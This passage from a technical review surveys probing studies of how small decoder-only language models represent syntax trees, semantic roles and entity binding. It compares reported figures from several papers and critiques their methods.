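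Roughly the same pattern holds for decoder-only models. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained structural probes on every layer of 13 such models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. UUAS rose to a plateau in the middle layers, with peaks of 56 to 67 per cent, and declined moderately towards the output. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that the best layer was in the first half of the network for most of their models.

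The peaks are well below BERT-large's 82.5, but Chen and Chin tested on web text, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The task is also harder for decoder-only models because they compute the vector at "the" before they process "cat", so only the vector at "cat" can adjust to bring the two words close together.

Structural probes recover some types of link much better than others, a difference hidden by averaging over all links. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each type of link separately in five models, including GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probes did best on links in fairly fixed phrases, such as the one between "was" and "chased" in "was chased". They did worst on links between clauses, as in "The dog barked because the cat ran". Links from verbs to their objects were easier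 to recover than links from verbs to their subjects. The frequency of each link type did not explain the ranking.

Two other factors accounted for most of it. One was the distance in words, whose effect was steep over the first few words and then levelled off. The other was the variety of words that a given type of link depends on. Vigneaux and colleagues suspect that a link is harder for an attention head to represent when the head has to pick out many dissimilar words. None of these patterns appeared in a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, so they can't come just from which words tend to occur together.

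Different parts of a tree may also form in different layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applied the expected-layer measure, described earlier for BERT, to individual parts. In BERT, small phrases such as "the dog" formed in lower layers and the overall structure around the main verb formed in higher ones. In two sizes of GPT-2, both formed in about the same layers. BERT's bottom-up order is therefore a poor guide to small decoder-only models.

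### Sentences built to mislead the probe

In ordinary text, many linked words are adjacent, so a probe can score well by favouring neighbours. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) built 80,000 simple sentences that let them vary one property at a time. They tested the structural probe and a later variant, the polar probe, which also recovers the direction and type of each link. The vectors came from layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Only BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, is small, so applying the results to decoder-only models with about 1 billion parameters requires some extrapolation.

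Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes recovered the link between subject and verb less accurately when the two were farther apart. They separated the words with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", and a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Deeper nesting also lowered accuracy. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", "fox" and "chases" stay adjacent however many clauses surround them, yet the probes recovered their link less often as more clauses were added. Distance had the larger effect when the two factors conflicted. In such sentences, the inner links are deeper but shorter, and the probes recovered them more reliably than the outer ones.

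Nouns between the subject and verb caused the most revealing errors. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link "moves" to both nouns, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues give "The keys to the cabinet are big" as an example of the kind of sentence the probe gets wrong. The probe made more mistakes when the two nouns agreed in number, and even more when the verb had the wrong form. The predictability of the words made little difference.

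The probes still did far better than a baseline that joins neighbouring words, and better overall than the raw activations without a trained map. A probe's error does not always mean that the language model lacks the link. Training text contains many links between adjacent words, which may bias the probe towards them. The model may also store part of the tree in a nonlinear form that a linear map distorts. A low UUAS is therefore weak evidence that a structure is absent, especially for long links.

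### Structure beyond the number of links

The probe's distances can also reflect information beyond the tree it was fitted to. PAIR found that in BERT the average probe distance between linked words ranges from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of link, although the tree distance is always 1. Chen and Chin tested for such extra information by holding the tree distance between two words fixed, changing the clause around them, and checking whether the probe's distance changed.

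Chen and Chin used 1,000 sets of three questions, such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The subject and verb of the inner clause ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") are one link apart in all three, so a probe that measured only tree distance would give the same number each time. But the measured distance was shorter in the "think" questions than in the "see" questions, and longer in the "expect" questions. Both differences appeared at most layers in all 13 models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the median shifts were −0.16 for "think" and +0.21 for "expect". Distances in the "see" questions were roughly 2 to 3 across the models.

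The extra "to" could explain the increase, because it stands between the two words. It can't explain the decrease, since "he" and "ate" are just as close together as "him" and "eat". Chen and Chin propose an explanation from Noam Chomsky's theory of phases, which are parts of a sentence that the grammar completes as units and then largely closes off. "He" and "ate" share a completed clause, which would draw them together, while "him" and "eat" in the "expect" question do not. But the theory also places a smaller phase boundary between "he" and "ate", which should push them apart. The explanation works only if the first effect outweighs the second, which the theory does not predict, so Chen and Chin present it as one possible account.

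Because the main verbs also differ, Chen and Chin ran a second version with "expect" in both places ("What did she expect he ate?"). In all 13 models, the inner subject and verb were again further apart with "to" than without it. This rules out the main verb as the cause of that ordering, but the extra word "to" could also explain it. The decrease relative to the "see" question is more informative, but it did not hold in four of the 13 models, where the median shift became slightly positive. They attribute this to "expect" being a less typical verb for that kind of clause.

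Their best evidence comes from activation patching. They ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and replaced the residual stream at "expect" with the one at "think" from another run. The words stay the same, so neither "to" nor the form of the inner verb can explain any change. If the model's vectors reflect phases, "him" and "eat" should move closer together while "what" and "him" move apart, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. In eight of the 13 models, all four changes went the predicted way. In three more, both changes went the predicted way for one direction of the swap. Swaps between verbs of the same kind had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

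Only four of the models have fewer than 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B fit the prediction fully, Qwen3 1.7B fits it in one direction, and Gemma 3 1B fits it in neither. Where the test succeeds, information about the type of clause spreads from the main verb to the vectors of later words. Chen and Chin measured only those later vectors, so the models' word predictions might not depend on the change.

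### Tree recovery and BLiMP scores in 32 models

If language models rely on trees like the ones probes recover, models whose trees are easier to decode might do better on grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Judging by their names, 24 have 3 billion or fewer, including Pythia 410M and 1.4B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 1B. They measured grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one.

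Agarwal and colleagues trained three probes on automatically produced trees for the Penn Treebank. The structural probe had 256 rows. The orthogonal probe can only rotate the vectors and then stretch or shrink each coordinate. The head-word probe makes a multiple-choice prediction of which word each word depends on, so its score accounts for the direction of links. To limit the influence of individual words, they subtracted each word's starting vector from its later ones. They then ran the best version of each probe on BLiMP's acceptable sentences.

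They also anticipated another explanation for a positive result. A better model may have better vectors for every purpose, which would raise both its probe score and its BLiMP score even if the tree played no part in its choices. They therefore trained a control probe on a task without syntax, predicting how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. The control probe's output hardly varied when they applied it to the same word in ten different sentences, so it had discarded the context.

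For each probe they fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score + error

| Probe | Slope β₁ | *p*-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control (at the structural probe's best layers) | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relationship, and adjusted R² is roughly the share of the differences between models that the line accounts for. A slope of 0.133 means a model with a UUAS ten points higher tends to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes differs reliably from zero. The control probe, which does not measure syntax, fits the BLiMP scores about as well as the structural probe.

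BLiMP groups its sets into 13 grammatical phenomena, and Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for each. Only anaphor agreement, which covers pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", gave a significant result, and it did so with the structural and orthogonal probes. For subject–verb agreement, where a tree should help most, the structural probe's results had a slightly negative slope and explained almost none of the variation.

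Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the anaphor result is due to chance, because the control probe also predicted one phenomenon, irregular verb forms, for no obvious reason. Their concern is reasonable, but the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and the structural result stayed significant when they added the control to the regression. However, the two successful probes don't independently confirm the result, because their scores on the 32 models are very similar.

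They then looked at single links in four of BLiMP's hardest sets. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate", which identifies the noun that the verb must agree with. For each sentence, they recorded whether the structural probe found the critical link and whether the model got the minimal pair right. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models.

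A match rate near 50 per cent is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on how often the model and the probe each succeed. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of pairs right and the probe finds the critical link in 40 per cent of sentences, all of them sentences the model gets right. Both then succeed in 40 per cent of cases and both fail in 10 per cent, for a match of 50 per cent. That is the highest match those success rates allow, compared with 42 per cent if the outcomes were unrelated. The low match rates do show that finding the critical link is a poor test of whether the model will choose correctly, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

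Finally, Agarwal and colleagues tested, for each model and each BLiMP set, whether UUAS was higher on pairs the model got right than on pairs it got wrong. The difference was significant for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 sets.

### Explaining the mismatch

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing for trees does not predict grammatical performance at all, which is a stronger claim than their regression supports. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57. Several of the models belong to the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The regression could easily have missed a moderate relationship, particularly as the models differ in much besides tree structure, including architecture and training data.

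Comparisons within a single model avoid some of this noise. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) added a component that feeds tree structure into Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Both UUAS and BLiMP scores rose, with the UUAS gains mainly in the lower and upper layers. But the added component may have improved both separately, so the result doesn't show that better trees caused the higher BLiMP scores.

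*Derivational Probing* found that the depth at which BERT forms the skeleton of a sentence differs between correct and incorrect choices on subject–verb agreement. This might explain why a single UUAS figure doesn't show the connection. But the evidence is thin, because BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentences and BERT-large on 17, and in these failures the skeleton formed too early in one model and too late in the other.

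The sentence-level comparison by Agarwal and colleagues is harder to dismiss as too coarse because it holds the model constant, but it has two limits. BLiMP builds each set from templates, so the trees within a set are similar and UUAS has little room to vary. Also, when a model gets nearly every pair right, there are few failures to compare.

Models may not need full trees to do well on BLiMP. To prefer "themselves" to "herself" after "Many girls insulted", a model needs to know that "girls" is plural and that the pronoun refers back to it. The two words aren't directly linked in the tree, since both depend on "insulted". UUAS gives the same weight to every link, including easy ones, such as the link between "the" and "dog", that have no bearing on the choice. This would explain the weak overall relationship without implying that models ignore structure. It explains the results for critical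 links less well, because Agarwal and colleagues chose those links for their relevance.

The BLiMP score is also an imperfect measure. Li and Kim found that sentence probabilities usually separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than probes do, but that probes do better on some BLiMP sets in nearly all models. On those sets, a model's probabilities understate what probes can decode from its activations.

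The more radical explanation is that the model does not use the decoded tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that earlier work found language models choose a verb form more confidently when an intervening noun has the same number as the subject, yet the probe is most likely to pick the wrong noun in those sentences. This mismatch suggests that the model does not use the tree to choose the verb form, but it is not decisive. Both nouns require the same verb form, so the model could follow the wrong link and still be right.

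Graichen and colleagues point to a similar discrepancy across the literature. Models do clearly better on some grammatical phenomena than on others, but probing studies are almost equally successful on all of them. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) raises the corresponding doubt about attention heads that link verbs to their subjects. Such a head may supply information that is also available elsewhere in the network, or its pattern may be a by-product of processing in other components. Agarwal and colleagues changed no activations, so their results can't show whether the model uses the tree alongside other cues or doesn't use it at all. Interventions can distinguish these cases, and researchers have tried them most directly on subject–verb agreement.

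## Probes for meaning and for who did what to whom

A probe can recover every link in a sentence's syntax tree without identifying who did what to whom. "Dog" is the subject of both "The dog bit the child" and "The dog was bitten by the child", but the dog does the biting only in the first. Researchers probe for these semantic roles with much the same classifiers they use for syntax. The scores are harder to interpret because the labels are vaguer and a classifier can often guess the role from the words alone.

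### Vague labels and easy guesses

Linguists have never agreed on a list of semantic roles, whereas annotators seldom disagree about whether "keys" is plural. *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023) follows the linguist David Dowty in treating agent (the doer) and patient (the one affected) as prototypes on a scale. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin explain in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* that, under this theory, agents have properties such as volition and starting the event, and patients have properties such as undergoing a change. A dog that bites is a typical agent, but the hammer in "The hammer breaks something quickly" starts the breaking without intending it, so calling it an agent is partly a choice. A probe may therefore score badly on such labels because it fails to reproduce the annotators' choices, even if the model represents the event well.

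Word identity, by contrast, makes scores too high. Vases are usually acted on and nurses usually act, so a probe that recognises these words can guess their roles without using the rest of the sentence. It would go wrong only on sentences like "Something hires the nurse swiftly", where the nurse is acted on. Li and Subramani found that word identity is easiest to read in the first layers, so a high score for meaning there is especially suspect.

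### The dog and the child

"The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" contain the same words, so a probe must also recover which noun goes with which part in the biting. But these two sentences are not enough to test this, because a probe that always picks the first noun gets both right. Adding the passive versions exposes that shortcut:

| Sentence | Who bit? | Guess: dogs bite | Guess: first noun |
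|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the child | dog | right | right |
| The child bit the dog | child | wrong | right |
| The child was bitten by the dog | dog | right | wrong |
| The dog was bitten by the child | child | wrong | wrong |

Each shortcut gets two of the four sentences right. A slightly better shortcut, "pick the first noun unless the sentence contains 'by'", gets all four right, so a convincing test needs a wider range of constructions.

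Early work on semantic roles used ordinary annotated text. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) introduced edge probing, in which a classifier predicts labelled links within a sentence, such as the role that connects a phrase to its verb. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues object that natural text probably contains few difficult cases, since plausibility and other shortcuts are often enough to identify the roles.

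### Reading roles from frozen models

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked how much a small model learns about roles from predicting text alone. They trained four decoder-only models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The smallest has 2 layers and 0.4 million parameters, and the largest has 8 layers and 56.7 million parameters, with both counts excluding the embeddings (the tables of token and position vectors).

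The QA-SRL dataset uses questions instead of role labels. It pairs a sentence such as "The dog took a long walk in the park" with questions such as "Who took a walk?", and each answer is a phrase from the sentence. The model's input is the question, a separator token and the sentence, in that order. The probe has two sets of weights, one to score each token as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end.

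The measure is F1, which combines the proportion of chosen tokens that are correct with the proportion of correct tokens that were chosen. If the answer is "the dog" and the probe picks "the dog took", the proportions are 2/3 and 1. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, here 80 per cent.

Griffiths and Musolesi compared three conditions. In the first, the layers keep their random starting parameters. In the second, the layers are pretrained and then frozen, so training on the task does not change them. In the third, full fine-tuning, training can change every parameter. The table gives average F1 over five runs, in per cent.

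| Parameters without embeddings | Untrained layers | Frozen pretrained layers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2M | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9M | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7M | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

At the largest size, pretraining adds 18.6 points to the untrained score, and fine-tuning adds another 21.1. Pretraining accounts for 47 per cent of the total gain, compared with 60 per cent at the smallest size. Pretraining's share falls because larger models gain much more from fine-tuning.

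The models were not completely frozen in the first two conditions, however, because Griffiths and Musolesi trained the token vectors along with the probe. The separator between the question and the sentence was new to the models, so they could not have processed the input properly with every vector fixed. But this meant training could adjust the vectors for "who" and "where" until the frozen layers responded in a useful way. At the largest model size, the token vectors contain about 23 million numbers, while the probe has only 1,536 weights.

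Griffiths and Musolesi point out that token vectors alone cannot distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog", and conclude that the frozen layers' attention must resolve the roles. This doesn't quite follow, because these models also add a position vector to each token, and a preference for earlier phrases would answer "Who bit someone?" correctly in both cases. The untrained condition controls for the extra parameters, but new token vectors can probably make more use of trained layers than of random ones. The 18.6-point gap therefore reflects both what the layers already represented and what the new vectors could get them to compute.

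Two stricter tests distinguish between these. When Griffiths and Musolesi froze every token vector except the separator's, the largest model scored 31.6 with pretrained layers and 28.0 with untrained ones. The gap shrank to 3.6 points but remained statistically significant. The next largest model had a gap of 2.7 points, and the two smallest showed no reliable gap.

In the other test, which involved no adaptation, Griffiths and Musolesi trained a separate probe on each layer of the pretrained models and got F1 scores between 10 and 26 per cent across layers and model sizes. These probes had only 500 training examples, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table. They compared the results with those from the same layers after adaptation, which doesn't show how an untrained network would have done. More helpfully, when they probed checkpoints from pretraining, the layers stayed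 about 10 points above the embeddings. The layers evidently add information that helps find the answer, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

One-way attention also limits the scores, as it does for tree probes. The vectors for the first phrase cannot reflect the verb, which comes later, so the probe gives that phrase the same score whether the verb is active or passive. It gets passive sentences right only when a later phrase scores higher. This limit applies to all three conditions, so it does not explain the gaps between them, but it makes 45 per cent a poor estimate of everything the model represents about the event.

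### Neurons selective for agents

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for MLP neurons tied to particular roles. They used an automatic labeller to assign roles to the answers, then found the principal components of neuron activity that best separated the roles. From each layer, they selected up to 20 neurons that contributed most to these components. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they trained a probe on the frozen model, set the selected neurons to zero and measured the change in F1 on answers with the matching role. The changes below are in percentage points, with standard deviations over five runs. The random column is the control for the agent neurons.

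| Model | Agent neurons | Random neurons | Time neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 | – |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −3.9 ± 1.6 |

Removing agent neurons considerably impairs the smallest model of each family but barely affects the largest. Griffiths and Musolesi infer that larger models spread information about roles over more components. In their own largest model, removing agent neurons raised agent F1 by 14.4 points, but this was a single run with a low starting score.

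The inference is plausible for agents but shaky as a general rule. Time neurons, which respond to phrases such as "yesterday", matter more in the larger GPT-2 model, not less. The procedure also removes at most 20 neurons per layer, which is a smaller share of a wider layer, so the effect could weaken even if the model stores roles in the same way.

A further analysis removed whole attention and MLP layers one at a time. In GPT-2 Small, about 11 of 24 such components accounted for 80 per cent of the total effect on agent F1, and in GPT-2 Medium about 21 of 48 did. The number nearly doubles because the larger model has twice as many components, but the share falls slightly, from 47 to 44 per cent. This analysis therefore gives little support to the idea that the larger model uses a more distributed code.

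The largest model tested in this work is Pythia-410M, so the trend may not extend to larger models. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) found compact role circuits in Pythia-1b, which is another reason not to assume that it does.

### Sentences in which either person could be the giver

QA-SRL uses natural sentences, so plausibility and word order may account for part of the scores. Denning and colleagues removed most of those cues in a study of BERT, GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B.

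Denning and colleagues began with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". In all four models, the vector for such a sentence was closer to that of the sentence with the roles swapped ("The author saved the lawyer") than to that of the passive version ("The author was saved by the lawyer"). People who rated the same kinds of pairs considered the passive version more similar. The models' sentence vectors therefore reflect grammatical construction more strongly than who did what to whom. Overall similarity can hide a small but clear signal, though, so the researchers also trained probes.

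For the probes, they wrote 50 sets of sentences about giving. Each set used 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and included a version of each with the giver and receiver swapped. For the decoder-only models, they took the vector at the final full stop, the first position where the model has read the whole sentence. They then subtracted one sentence's vector from another's and trained a linear classifier on the difference to tell whether the two sentences had the same giver. They trained each classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, where chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

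Accuracy was below 60 per cent for most layers. The best was layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 59 to 67 per cent. Its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which constructions were held out, so the classifier had not learned a general rule. A classifier using the attention weights of a single head in layer 11 of BERT did much better. It reached 79 per cent, and its accuracy barely fell when the two sentences differed more in form. In this head, the attention weight from the verb to the giver is higher than to the receiver.

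The weak result for the residual stream is partly due to the method. If the vector at the full stop recorded who the giver was, subtracting the vectors of two sentences with the same giver would give roughly zero. With different givers, the direction of the difference would depend on the people involved. Telling these cases apart requires the length of the difference, but a linear classifier uses only its direction. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the information may be nonlinear or sit at other tokens. Their test is evidence against a simple, general signal for roles at the end of a sentence. How GPT-2 handles roles elsewhere remains unknown, because they could apply their attention test only to BERT.

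### Form and meaning in the same models

He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared form and meaning directly by training probes on minimal pairs at every layer. They used BLiMP for form and COMPS for meaning. COMPS has 49,340 pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture", where only the first is true. They trained each probe to recognise the acceptable sentence in a pair from the vector at each sentence's last token. They tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, all well above 3 billion parameters.

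To allow for memorisation, they gave each sentence a random vector, trained the same classifier on those vectors and used its F1, *r*, to adjust the real score:

adjusted score = F1 × (1 + (0.5 − *r*)/0.5)

If the classifier scores 0.5 on random vectors, the real score stands. If it scores 0.55, the real score drops by a tenth.

Probes on the last layer reached 97 per cent on syntax, while prompting the same models to choose the better sentence gave 56.1 per cent. Probe scores were lower for word forms, lower still for phenomena on the border of syntax and meaning, and lowest for COMPS. He and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which each task reached 95 per cent of its own peak. In all six models, that layer came later on average for meaning than for form. Llama 3 needed fewer layers than Llama 2 to reach it for meaning, although both models have 32, so the depth at which a model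 represents concepts depends partly on its training.

This is the clearest evidence for "form first", but COMPS tests knowledge of the world. A model could perfectly encode who did what to whom without encoding what a whisk does. The two tasks may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to layers. For example, COMPS was much easier when the two objects were chosen at random than when they were related.

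The random vectors are also a weak control. Researchers can use them to detect a classifier that memorizes whole sentences, but not one that relies on a telltale word, because sentences that share words get unrelated vectors. This problem affects at least one BLiMP task, ellipsis, where the starting vectors were enough for the classifier before any layer had added context.

### Objects, relations and analogies in Llama 3.2 3B

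An informal study posted on an online forum probed the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, a model closer to the size this report covers, using very short texts. For "An apple", the probe predicted properties such as whether the object is edible, and was most accurate in layers 2 to 7. For texts that mention two things, it predicted, for example, how closely related people judge them to be, and was most accurate around layers 8 to 12. For analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", it classified each as valid or scrambled, and was most accurate in layers 10 to 15.

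The study deserves little weight by itself. It is a single post without published code, one of its datasets is private, and it used only fifty analogies. It reports no control task or comparison with an untrained network, and the last two ranges overlap. A probe could also learn properties such as "edible" from word identity.

Still, combining four words takes more steps than looking up one, which would explain why analogies peak later whether or not meaning in general belongs to later layers. Brief grammar tests in the same study fit this explanation, though the author considered them inconclusive. Past, present and future were easiest to tell apart in layers 3 to 5, but the contrast between simple and perfect tenses ("ate" and "has eaten") kept getting clearer until layer 14, as deep as the analogy peak.

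### Whether syntax comes first

The idea that models process syntax early and meaning later comes mainly from research on BERT. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* placed semantic roles after parsing. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged this idea for BERT itself in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They used a probe that also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and found stronger regularities than the order of the layers.

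*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) revives the idea for GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama without using probes. It finds vectors that repel others in the early layers, mostly those of function words such as "the" and "of", and vectors that attract others in the later layers. The early pattern is weak evidence that a model encodes sentence structure, because a vocabulary list is enough to identify function words.

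For small decoder-only models, the slogan doesn't hold as a general rule. The reviews and experiments on syntax found that tree probes usually do best in the middle layers. If models worked out roles only after the tree, role probes should peak later still. In Pythia, Griffiths and Musolesi found the best layer for roles at 17, 33 and 42 per cent of the way up in the 70M, 160M and 410M models. In GPT-2, it was at 92 per cent in the small version and 71 per cent in the medium one. The peak can therefore be at very different depths in models of similar size. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 doesn't follow a simple sequence either. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found syntax spread fairly evenly over its layers and meaning concentrated in the inner ones.

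The results better fit a narrower claim, that information a model can get from a single word is available early, while information that depends on several words tends to become decodable later. The single-word information can be grammatical, like the plural in "keys", or semantic, like the fact that apples are edible. To distinguish this pattern from a true order of syntax and meaning, researchers would have to probe one model for both the subject and the agent of the same sentences, half of them passive. Both probes would then involve the same words and distances, and would differ only in the kind of information.

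## How models represent the layout of their input: order, position and binding

The text "The apple is in box A. The key is in box B. Box B contains the" should continue with "key". Keys have no special connection with box B, so a model can get the answer only from the layout of the text. If every word and full stop is one token, counting from 0, "apple" is at position 1, "key" at 8 and the first "B" at 12, and the model makes its prediction at the final "the", position 17. Besides these positions, the model could represent the order of mention (the apple's box comes first, the key's second) and the binding, meaning which item is in which box.

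Small edits to the input show how order, position and binding differ. Adding an opening phrase such as "As we know," shifts every position without changing the order or the binding. Swapping the first two sentences changes the order but leaves the key in box B. Swapping only the words "apple" and "key" puts the apple in box B. The right answer depends only on the binding, but a model may still use the order of mention to find it.

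### Tags, order and names

One hypothesis is that the model adds a shared tag to both halves of a fact as it reads, say tag 1 to "apple" and "A" and tag 2 to "key" and "B". To answer what is in box B, it looks for the item with the same tag as "B". Feng and Steinhardt proposed this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). Another hypothesis is that the model uses the question to set an index, "second fact", and fetches the item from that fact. The model could also look the fact up by content, searching for the earlier "B" and reading the item stored there.

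The tag and the index can be compatible explanations. "Key" comes before "B", so the tag on "key" can't depend on the name of the box, but it could naturally record that this is the second fact.

One-way attention also complicates lookup by content. The vector at "key" can't contain "B", which comes later, so a search for "B" won't find "key" directly, but it can find the vector at "B", which may hold a pointer back to "key". In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) call retrieval through such a pointer "reflexive" and retrieval through the name in the question "lexical".

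They also devised a test in which each possibility leads to a different answer. With boxes, the first prompt puts the apple in A, the key in B, the coin in C and the ring in D, and asks about box D. The second puts the apple in B, the coin in A, the key in C and the ring in D, and asks about box A. The researcher runs both prompts, then replaces the vector at the last position of the first run with the one from the second.

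| What the moved vector carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| "the second fact" | key |
| "box A" | apple |
| a pointer to "coin" | coin |
| nothing about the question | ring |

The answer "coin" does not show whether the moved vector contained a pointer or the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an answer that did not occur in the receiving prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, moving the vector just before retrieval no longer produced that answer, while moving it one layer later did. This result favours the pointer explanation, because a pointer cannot retrieve a word that is not in the prompt.

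A tag that merely numbers the facts also predicts "key" in this test. To look for tags, a researcher has to change the stored facts and leave the question alone. Feng and Steinhardt did this with two-sentence prompts, one placing Alice in the capital of France and the other placing Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 prompts:

Δ = average vector at the second country − average vector at the first country

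The countries vary from prompt to prompt, so they largely cancel out. Adding Δ to the vector at "France" and subtracting it from the one at "Thailand" should swap the tags without changing the countries. If the model matches tags, it should now place Alice in Bangkok.

In LLaMA 30B, accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the people's tags as well restored it to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Tags from other tasks often worked too. With three people to keep apart, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the original task's tags and 33 per cent for guessing.

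Feng and Steinhardt also altered the rotary embeddings so that the stored vectors appeared to swap positions in the text, and the answers barely changed. This result rules out a model that counts tokens when it answers, but not one that uses order of mention, because the model could have encoded the order in the tag while processing the text.

The evidence for tags is weaker for models near 1 billion parameters. Swapping tags worked better in the larger Pythia and LLaMA models, and Feng and Steinhardt report that only the larger models used them. They also found a question-answering task in which the model relied on a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

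### The second fact, whoever it is about

Better evidence for small models comes from Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, a study of the vector at the end of the question. Zhou's hypothesis is that in some middle or later layer this vector has the form

*h* = *c* + *a*ₚ + error

where *c* depends on the list of facts, *p* is the place in the list of the fact that the question asks about, and *a*ₚ is an "address" that is the same for all lists. Changing the question from the first fact to the second should then always add the same vector, *a*₂ − *a*₁. Reversing the two facts should turn that change around, even though the names in the questions stay the same.

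In two-fact lists, both predictions held in direction for all 14 models that Zhou tested, and almost perfectly for Qwen2.5 1.5B. In that model, the change for a new pair of names had an average cosine of 0.97 with the change estimated from other names, and reversing the facts gave −0.96. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite direction.

Zhou then used the average change to steer answers. In a list of four facts that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", adding the vector for "first to second" to a question about Petra should produce "amaranth". The table gives the percentage of such cases that produced the predicted answer. The next column shows the effect of inserting the model's own vector for a question about the target fact, which is roughly the best that changing this one vector could achieve. The last column shows the share of the variation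 between questions about the same list that the fact's position explains.

| Model and prompt | Average change | Own vector | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 67.3 | 82.0 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 72.0 | 95.7 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 80.0 | 94.1 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, chat | 48.0 | 66.1 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 41.9 | 85.4 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 51.5 | 93.9 | 51 |

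Random directions hit the target in less than 2 per cent of cases. The low figure for the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B is mostly due to the chat format, since the same weights reached 72.2 per cent with a plain prompt. Model size made no consistent difference, and Qwen2.5 32B reached only 55.1 per cent. Zhou tested no models below 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether Pythia-1b or Llama 3.2 1B works this way.

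In simple lists, the second fact also contains the second name and sits at a predictable distance from the question, so a model could represent the order of facts, the order of names or the distance in tokens. Zhou separated these possibilities in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", for example, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 per cent of such cases, the vector for the question was closer to the average vector for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position. Steering still followed the order of facts when filler text changed the distances in tokens.

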